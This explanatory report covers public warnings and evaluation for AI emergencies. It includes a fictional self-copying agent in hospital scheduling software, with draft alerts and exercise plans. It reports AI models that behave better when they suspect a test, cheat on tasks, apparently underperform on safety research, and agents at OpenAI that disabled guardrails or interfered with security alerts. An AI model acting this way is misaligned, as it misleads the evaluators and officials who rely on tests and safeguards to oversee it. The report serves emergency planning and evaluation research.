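Apollo Research writes that AI models often behave better when they think they are being tested, and expects the problem to grow as models become more capable. Some of the best evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on an earlier Claude model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with recognising tests, and misbehaviour increased moderately. Because they changed the signal itself, the result is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

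Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on very few of peralice's other purpose-built tests, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. The purpose-built tests alone would therefore have made it look more honest than it was. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

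Models differ widely in how much they change their answers when told they are being watched. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might see their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

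The effect on a test's overall result may still be small. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which models mentioned being in a test in about 3 to 6 percent of runs, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall refusal rate by about one percentage point at most (6 percent of 18), though awareness that the models didn't mention could add to this.

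Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

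The explanation may be that the models misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, they succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, probably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models it was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The real situations matched the test only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

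The models also mentioned being in a test in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real situations, far more often than in ordinary use. This is perhaps because a warning during a task looks like something a tester would put there. An AI system could therefore mistake a real emergency for a test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that evaluation awareness can make a test overstate or understate misbehaviour, and that a setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model talked so much about being in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. If officials had heard only that Apollo found nothing egregious, they might have thought the model was safe.

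### What a clean result is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous. Their test detects 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. In 1,000 such cases, 100 systems are dangerous and 900 safe. Twenty dangerous systems and 810 safe ones pass the test, so a system that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous (20 ÷ 830).

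Now suppose that, of the 80 dangerous systems the test would have caught, half recognise it and pass. Sixty dangerous systems now pass along with the 810 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 6.9 percent chance of being dangerous (60 ÷ 870). Both figures follow from Bayes' rule, with passing the test in place of a company's warning. The last row of the table covers the problem Hsu and Arnesen found, that models do worse because they misjudge a test's purpose.

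| Situation | Dangerous systems that fail | Safe systems that fail | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system recognises the test | 80% | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| Half of those it would have caught recognise it and pass | 40% | 10% | 6.9% | 31% |
| All of those it would have caught recognise it and pass | 0% | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Safe systems misjudge its purpose and fail more often | 80% | 30% | 3.1% | 23% |

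If every dangerous system passes the test and some safe ones fail, a clean result leaves officials slightly more worried than before, because dangerous systems make up a larger share of those that pass.

Several clean results from similar tests can be less reassuring than they look, because repeating a test may not help if dangerous systems recognise it. If no system recognises the test and the results are independent, passing a second test of the same quality reduces the chance that a system is dangerous from 2.4 to 0.5 percent. But suppose half of all dangerous systems recognise every such test and always pass, while the rest fail each test 80 percent of the time. The chance of danger is then again 6.9 percent after one clean result, and still 6.7 percent after two.

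Whether the difference between 2.4 and 6.9 percent matters depends on the precaution. Cutting a hospital's connection for a night was worthwhile above a 0.5 percent chance of an attack. Both figures exceed that, so a clean result would not justify reconnecting. A $50 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is worthwhile above 5 percent, which falls between the two figures, so evaluation awareness would change that decision.

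Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems would recognise a test and pass it. Anthropic's 43 percent cannot be used as an estimate, because it is a share of transcripts from one model and includes choices that may have made no difference to safety. Officials should ask for the result to be calculated for several assumed shares rather than one.

They should also ask how realistic the test was. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method that places a new model in simulated versions of real use. Models classified these simulations as tests about as often as they classified real use that way, and much less often than traditional tests. The method is promising for common kinds of misbehaviour, but a simulation of ordinary use may never include the rare situation in which a system becomes dangerous. Outsiders have begun to check such work. Transluce's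 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

### Reacting to a warning or tampering with it

Human attackers change their plans when they learn what defenders know, so officials should expect the same from a criminal or a hostile government using AI. There is still only an argument that an AI system would change its plans on its own after a public warning. An agent that can search the internet could find the warning, and some models already behave differently when a prompt mentions a test or an observer. The Hugging Face attack can't settle the question because it ended three days before the company disclosed it.

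Humans have also tampered with public warnings. In April 2017, a hacker set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas. The closest evidence for AI concerns alerts inside a company. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) and Infobae report that agents have interfered with safeguards or security alerts during real use at OpenAI, in one case after misreading an instruction. These incidents are very different from an AI system deliberately falsifying a government's warning, which people have only argued could happen.

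Sceptics doubt that present systems have the lasting aims such behaviour would require. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a researcher thinks models could learn to game their training but doubts that the model discussed was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it could not carry out long tasks. This reason applies less to newer models, which companies increasingly train for such tasks.

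A more recent dispute concerns GPT-6 Astra, which completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist when a task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when a matched task was described as capabilities work. Some observers found this terrifying, but Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, wrote that there was no evidence the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

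The sceptics make a good case against assuming that an AI system will follow the news, wait for an alert to expire and then cause harm. Their case gives much less reason to trust tests that find no problems, because a model can behave better in a test without a plan that lasts from one day to the next. It only has to detect something artificial about the task and change its behaviour during the test, and several experiments suggest that models do this.

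### What to publish and what to withhold

If people can read a warning and act on it, so can whoever or whatever is causing the danger. Officials could warn only a few trusted organisations, but then most of those at risk would hear nothing. Suppose a confidential notice gets 400 of 1,000 hospitals to disconnect from a supplier, while a public warning gets 900 to disconnect. The public warning protects more hospitals unless the intruder then finds another way into more than 500 of the 900. Disconnecting is a good measure to publicise because knowing about it does not help an intruder much, whereas an intruder who learns that one internet address is blocked can switch to another.

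Not all details are equally useful to recipients and intruders. The last column of the table gives a judgement for each.

| Detail | Value to recipients | Value to an intruder | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective action and deadline | High | Some, since it shows how long the opportunity will last | Publish |
| Symptoms that users can notice | High where symptoms exist | Low, if they come with the damage | Publish |
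| Technical traces to look for in logs | High for organisations with security staff | High, because the intruder can stop leaving them | Send to organisations in confidence first, and publish later |
| How investigators detected the intruder | Low | High | Withhold, but show independent reviewers |

The technical traces are the hardest case, because a list sent to thousands of organisations will probably leak. Officials can reduce the damage by sending the list with a short deadline, so that most hospitals run the check before the intruder can adapt.

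Officials can lose the public's trust by withholding details, and an agency could use secrecy to hide a mistake. Officials should say that they are withholding something and why, for example: "We are not describing how we found the intruder, because that could help it avoid us. Independent specialists have seen the evidence." They should also publish the details once an attacker can no longer use them.

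### Planning for a hazard that may react

The advice to give people a clear action, deadline and reason still applies. No one has shown that keeping any of these secret would make an AI hazard less dangerous, and the colour-coded alerts show how little people can do without them. But when choosing which action to recommend, planners should prefer precautions that still work if an intruder knows about them.

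Planners should drop any rule that cancels a warning or ends an emergency solely because a system passed a test. A failed test should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic warning, because the system may have misunderstood the test's purpose. When a system passes, officials should also check logs of its real use, and keep precautions that are easy to maintain in place until the logs are consistent with the test result.

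Officials need to take the same care with the all-clear. After a tornado, they can announce that the danger has passed, but an intruder that has gone quiet may have left or may be waiting. Officials can say when the next update will come without promising when the precautions will end. They should lift the precautions only once they have evidence that someone has removed the intruder or closed its way in, not just because several days have passed without incident.

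## Writing and testing a warning about an AI emergency

Advice about invisible hazards, divided experts, self-interested companies and adaptable intruders is useful only if it fits into a message that a busy person can read in a minute or two. A fictional emergency shows what such a message could look like.

Suppose 400 hospitals use scheduling software called Slotwell. One Tuesday, the company that makes it discovers that an AI agent one hospital was using to fill cancelled appointments has been copying itself into other hospitals' Slotwell systems. The company tells the Health Ministry at 11:30 a.m. By 1 p.m., investigators have found the agent in 50 hospitals, and it has changed or deleted appointments at 11 of them. They have found no sign of it in patient records or medical devices. Nobody knows whether the agent is malfunctioning or someone is directing it.

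### Two draft warnings

The first draft is for the people who run the hospitals' systems:

> To every hospital that uses Slotwell scheduling software, 1 p.m. Tuesday. Other hospitals do not need to act.
>
> Disconnect Slotwell from your network and the internet by 2 p.m. today, even if it seems to be working normally. Leave it switched on, and do not delete, update or restore anything. Keep patient records, telephones and medical devices running. Book patients on paper, and see anyone who arrives with an appointment letter or message.
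>
> An AI agent is copying itself from one hospital's Slotwell system to the next. It has changed or deleted appointments at 11 hospitals. We have found no sign of it in patient records or medical devices. We do not know when it might reach your hospital.
>
> Slotwell's maker reported this to the Health Ministry at 11:30 a.m. Specialists from the National Cyber Agency, who have no financial ties to the company, have examined its logs and confirmed that the agent is spreading. The army's hospitals disconnected Slotwell at 12:40 p.m.
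>
> To check this message, ring the agency on the number in your emergency plan. Stay disconnected until we tell you to reconnect. We will send the next update at 4 p.m., even if nothing has changed.

The second is for the public:

> The Health Ministry and the National Cyber Agency issued this warning at 1 p.m. An AI program has changed appointments at 11 hospitals. Emergency departments are open. If you have an appointment today or tomorrow, go at the original time. Ignore texts and emails that change it. You do not need to do anything to your phone or computer. The next update will be at 4 p.m. on TV and radio.

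In a real emergency, technical advisers would have to settle details such as whether to leave the software switched on.

### Hazard, location, time and source

Both drafts cover the five topics that researchers recommend for any warning. Because the hazard will be new to most recipients, the drafts describe what the agent does to appointments and avoid phrases such as "rogue AI", which would frighten people without explaining what might happen to them. Neither draft says whether the agent is malfunctioning or under someone's control, since hospitals should disconnect in either case. The drafts also leave out how investigators found the agent, because that could help it avoid detection.

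In an AI emergency, whether people are at risk depends on the software they use rather than where they are. A family can check a map to see whether it lives in a flood zone, but a hospital manager may not know that a contractor runs the appointment desk on Slotwell. Planners should ask hospitals to keep a list of their software, including products that suppliers sell under another name.

The users of a software product are also not confined to one area, so a warning is hard to limit to them. The National Academies committee describes research in which people forwarded phone alerts to others outside the target area. Someone who should stay indoors could then receive a message telling people to evacuate. The operator draft will also reach hospitals that use a rival product, so its first line says who should act and who need not. Forwarding can also help, because a message from a friend can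 make the official one more credible, and because some people outside the target group need the information, such as a daughter who drives her father to his appointments.

Officials may not be able to say when the harm will begin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control of an AI system gradually and then suddenly, rather than overnight with obvious warning signs. The operator draft says that nobody knows when the agent might arrive, but it still sets a deadline. Officials can base the deadline on how fast the agent is spreading. If the number of affected hospitals doubles every hour, the agent will be in 100 hospitals at 2 p.m., 200 at 3 p.m. and all 400 at 4 p.m. A 2 p.m. deadline could protect up to 300 hospitals, and a 3 p.m. deadline only 200. The spread might slow, but officials can't count on that.

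The ministry issues the warning, and the agency confirms the danger after examining the evidence itself. Both belong to the same government, so confirmation from a hospital association or university team that had also read the logs would be more convincing. Recipients must also be able to check that the message is genuine. A careful IT manager will be suspicious of an urgent email telling her to disconnect a system, because criminals send emails like that. The draft refers her to a phone number she already has, since a forger could put a false one in the message.

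False messages are likely to circulate in any AI emergency. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a report from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, which found that people increasingly use AI tools to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence after attacks and other crises. The report calls for clear protocols for the government's response. In this emergency, the agent could also send false messages itself, because hospitals use Slotwell to text patients about their appointments. Officials must not send the warning through Slotwell, and they need to tell patients to ignore its texts.

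### What people can usefully do

Guidance is the hardest part of a warning to write, especially for the public. American officials have plenty of help writing instructions for older hazards. For *Improving Public Messaging for Evacuation and Shelter-in-Place*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a national laboratory review the research on how people understand and make decisions about those two actions. Neither evacuating nor sheltering in place would help against an AI agent in a scheduling system.

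Whether people follow a warning may depend heavily on the action it recommends. Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, tested the PADM with telephone surveys in a community near petrochemical plants, reaching 400 residents in each of 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012. The recommended response to a chemical release was to shelter indoors. Residents' views of protective actions, and of what the other parties involved expected, predicted whether they intended to shelter, but their views of the threat did not.

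A local campaign used a character called Wally Wise Guy to teach people to shelter. Residents' opinions of Wally correlated with their views of protective actions and with their intention to shelter, and his advice about what works predicted that intention. This might mean that the campaign succeeded, or that people who already planned to shelter liked him more.

The surveys measured intentions rather than behaviour in a chemical release. The result also differs from hurricane research, in which people who expect severe personal harm are more likely to leave. People who live beside chemical plants may be so used to the danger that differences in how they see it no longer affect their plans. Recipients of a first AI warning will not have had years to get used to the threat, so the message still has to explain it. But if the result holds for AI, making the danger sound worse will do little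 to persuade a hospital manager who doubts that disconnecting works. Officials would do better to explain in advance why it works, and to have hospital associations say publicly that they expect members to do it.

Households have much less to do than hospitals. They can't remove the agent, and most people have no appointment that week. The public draft asks patients to keep their original appointment times and ignore messages that change them. This advice is useful only because the hospital draft tells hospitals to see anyone who turns up. The public draft also tells people they don't need to do anything to their phones or computers. This claims less than saying the devices are safe, which officials could not promise.

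Giving everyone something extra to do, such as changing their passwords, would not help in this case and would distract people from the instruction about appointments. If households have nothing useful to do, officials should say so and concentrate on the operators.

The public draft has 356 characters, so it would just fit into an American phone alert. But a phone alert would interrupt millions of people to reach the few with appointments, so television, radio, hospital websites and signs at hospital entrances would be better. The National Academies committee also reports concern that a link in a phone alert could overload the network if many people opened it within seconds, so the draft directs people to television and radio for the next update.

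### What AI emergency proposals ask for

Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies, mostly by preparing organisations. The US government's AI Action Plan gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the task of adding AI to the standards and practices of incident response teams (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Response*). In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in five countries published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the partners, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Such guidance is not written for patients, though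 a hospital's IT department can learn a good deal from it.

China has gone further in treating AI as a national emergency. Its emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to an article in The Strategist that urges Australia to do the same. Britain's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, although a separate government register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

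Researchers' proposals for AI emergencies focus on detecting and stopping them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations to the US government, including a hotline staffed by experts and regular drills. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026) plans in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* for catastrophes in which authorities might have to shut down data centres, networks or even electricity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits measures for AI into the four phases of China's emergency system. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, is unusual in covering what leaders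 should say during a crisis.

| Proposal | Main tasks for governments | Main tasks for developers | Provision for telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Interview company staff, place auditors in companies, set up a response unit | Protect their models from theft | None in the ten recommendations; the unit alerts national security advisers |
| Somani and colleagues | Agree on signs of lost control, consider mandatory reporting | Write and practise escalation rules, prepare containment | None in the main recommendations |
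| Gruetzemacher | Prepare and authorise shutdowns of infrastructure | Build in automatic shutdowns | None among the measures for each level of severity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Set up reporting channels, require safety policies | Test for dangerous capabilities, restrict dangerous models | Reports to regulators "and/or the public" |
| Chatham House | Prepare explanations of a crisis, open diplomatic back-channels | Share information with governments | Explanations that build understanding and support while avoiding panic |

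None of these proposals covers what a household should do, who would tell it, or when the emergency would be over. That is understandable in work about controlling AI systems, but a government that adopted one would still need a separate public warning plan. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does ask who speaks to the public when false messages fill people's feeds. Its author has worked in humanitarian emergencies for five years.

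Chatham House's aim of avoiding panic should not lead officials to hold back information, since panic is rare in disasters.

The reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union don't fill the gap because "reporting is not response", as The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* puts it. The deadlines can also be too long. In the fictional emergency, the agent would be in every hospital within hours. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

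Emergency powers would help if a company were slow to cooperate. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a think tank report, says that in a crisis Britain should be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. But the government would have to explain these steps to the people who use the models.

Officials most need to explain a shutdown when it does more harm than the AI system has done so far. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. For an AI system that actively resists control, he recommends increasingly severe measures that people must authorise. At the extreme, cutting off electricity could endanger people on life support. A circuit breaker could also disconnect a service before officials have time to write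 a message. Planners should therefore draft a public message for each planned shutdown in advance and include it in the shutdown procedure.

AI companies are also making plans, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that the scenarios include disruption of banking, telecommunications, power and water, and that one topic is how to educate Congress afterwards. Governments should ask to see what the companies plan to tell customers in the first hours, so that it does not contradict the official warning.

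### Testing the drafts

People who write a warning are poor judges of its clarity because they already know what it means. Planners should test the operator draft on duty managers and IT staff who had no part in writing it, and the public draft on patients, including people who read with difficulty or speak another language. Participants should read the message once, then explain in their own words whether it applies to them, what they would do first, by when, and how they would check the message. An IT manager who says she would reinstall Slotwell has misunderstood the draft, even if she found it clear.

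In the second stage, officials send the operator draft, clearly marked as an exercise, to hospitals that know which week it will arrive but not the hour. Hospital staff take every step except disconnecting the live system, or they disconnect a practice copy instead. Organisers should include some hospitals that don't use Slotwell, to see whether any act. They should also staff the telephone number, send the 4 p.m. update and then announce the end of the emergency.

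Organisers record what share of recipients get through each step. Suppose that 90 percent receive the message, 80 percent of those understand it, 70 percent of those believe it and 60 percent of those act. The share of all recipients who act is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 percent

The table shows how that would change if officials improved one step at a time.

| Change | Receive | Understand | Believe | Act | Share of all recipients who act |
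|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone receives the message | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| More people believe it | 90% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| More believers act | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 40% |

Here even perfect delivery adds only four percentage points to the share of people who act, although agencies often concentrate on reaching more people. This is partly because delivery was already good and could rise by only 10 points, while belief rose by 20. If belief also rose by only 10 points, to 80 percent, 35 percent would act. Officials should also consider how hard each improvement would be, since adding a channel may be much easier than winning people's trust.

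The calculation assumes that improving one step leaves the other rates unchanged, which may be false if the people who are hardest to reach are also the least likely to believe officials. Some people also skip steps. For example, a night manager may disconnect because her hospital's rules require it, whatever she thinks of the warning. Organisers should count her among those who act, but record separately that she was following a rule.

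A small exercise gives only rough figures. If 30 percent of 50 hospitals act, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 43 percent. To compare two drafts, organisers should assign them at random, and would need roughly 450 recipients per draft to have a good chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 30 and 39 percent. That is possible with patients but not with 400 hospitals, so small differences between operator drafts will probably remain uncertain.

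### Timing each step

A hospital that disconnects after the agent has arrived counts as having acted, but has gained much less, so organisers need to time each step too. Here is an invented record from one hospital:

| Step | Time | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | 1:02 p.m. | |
| Someone reads it | 1:11 p.m. | 9 |
| Staff establish that the hospital uses Slotwell | 1:20 p.m. | 9 |
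| The agency confirms the message by telephone | 1:48 p.m. | 28 |
| The director approves disconnecting | 2:05 p.m. | 17 |
| Staff disconnect Slotwell | 2:15 p.m. | 10 |

The hospital missed the 2 p.m. deadline by 15 minutes. It would have finished at 1:58 if the duty manager had been allowed to disconnect without the director's approval. Having more people answer the agency's telephone could have saved as much time or more. Rewriting the message would not have shortened either delay.

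### Failures to look for

Times and percentages can miss some failures, so organisers should also have observers in the hospitals and keep a record of calls and messages.

| Failure | How it shows | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Endless confirmation-seeking | Staff ring the agency, the company and other hospitals, and are still checking at the deadline | More staff on the telephone, and confirmation from a second body in the first message |
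| Action by the wrong people | Hospitals without Slotwell disconnect systems, or patients elsewhere cancel appointments | A clearer first line about who should act |
| The wrong action | Staff shut down the whole network, or delete what investigators need | Fewer instructions, and practice beforehand |
| Nobody has the authority | Staff believe the message but wait for a director | A named person and a written rule |
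| Contradictory instructions | The company tells customers to install an update while officials forbid it | Agreement with the company before an emergency |
| No clear end | Some hospitals reconnect after the 4 p.m. update, and others still use paper after the all-clear | A separate message that announces the end and says how to reconnect |

Organisers may overlook the last of these if they end the exercise once everyone has disconnected. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat recreates the original danger. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until investigators have finished checking them. Hospitals could practise this by reconnecting a few Slotwell systems first and waiting for the agency's approval before reconnecting the rest.

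Fixing one failure can cause another. If officials remove the telephone number to save time, more people may suspect a hoax. Officials should therefore run the exercise again after each important change.

### What an exercise can't reveal

Participants in an exercise know that no patients are in danger, so they may do less than in a real emergency because disconnecting seems pointless. They may also do more because they know someone is watching. In the hurricane research, official warnings were more weakly associated with leaving in imagined storms than in real ones, which suggests that people may do less in exercises. But hospitals that have prepared for an exercise all week might be faster than hospitals warned on a busy winter night. Planners should use the results to compare drafts and find weak steps, not treat 30 percent as a forecast.

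Exercises are also much shorter than some emergencies. Staff who cope with paper bookings for an afternoon may give up after a week, when appointments have piled up and no one has seen the agent for days. Organisers can invent a sceptical expert or a false message, but they can't reproduce thousands of worried patients ringing at once. Organisers also can't tell how a real agent would respond to the warning, because the people playing the agent will only do what they think of.

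Officials could make the public test more realistic by concealing that it was an exercise, but this deliberate false alarm might cause some patients to miss treatment. Planners could learn more safely how people behave under pressure by studying ordinary software failures and criminal cyberattacks. Each time one of these forces a hospital to disconnect a system, staff could record when they received the warning, when they confirmed it, who approved the disconnection and how long the disconnection took. Planners could then see whether the hospitals that did well in the exercise also did well in real incidents, when patients were waiting.
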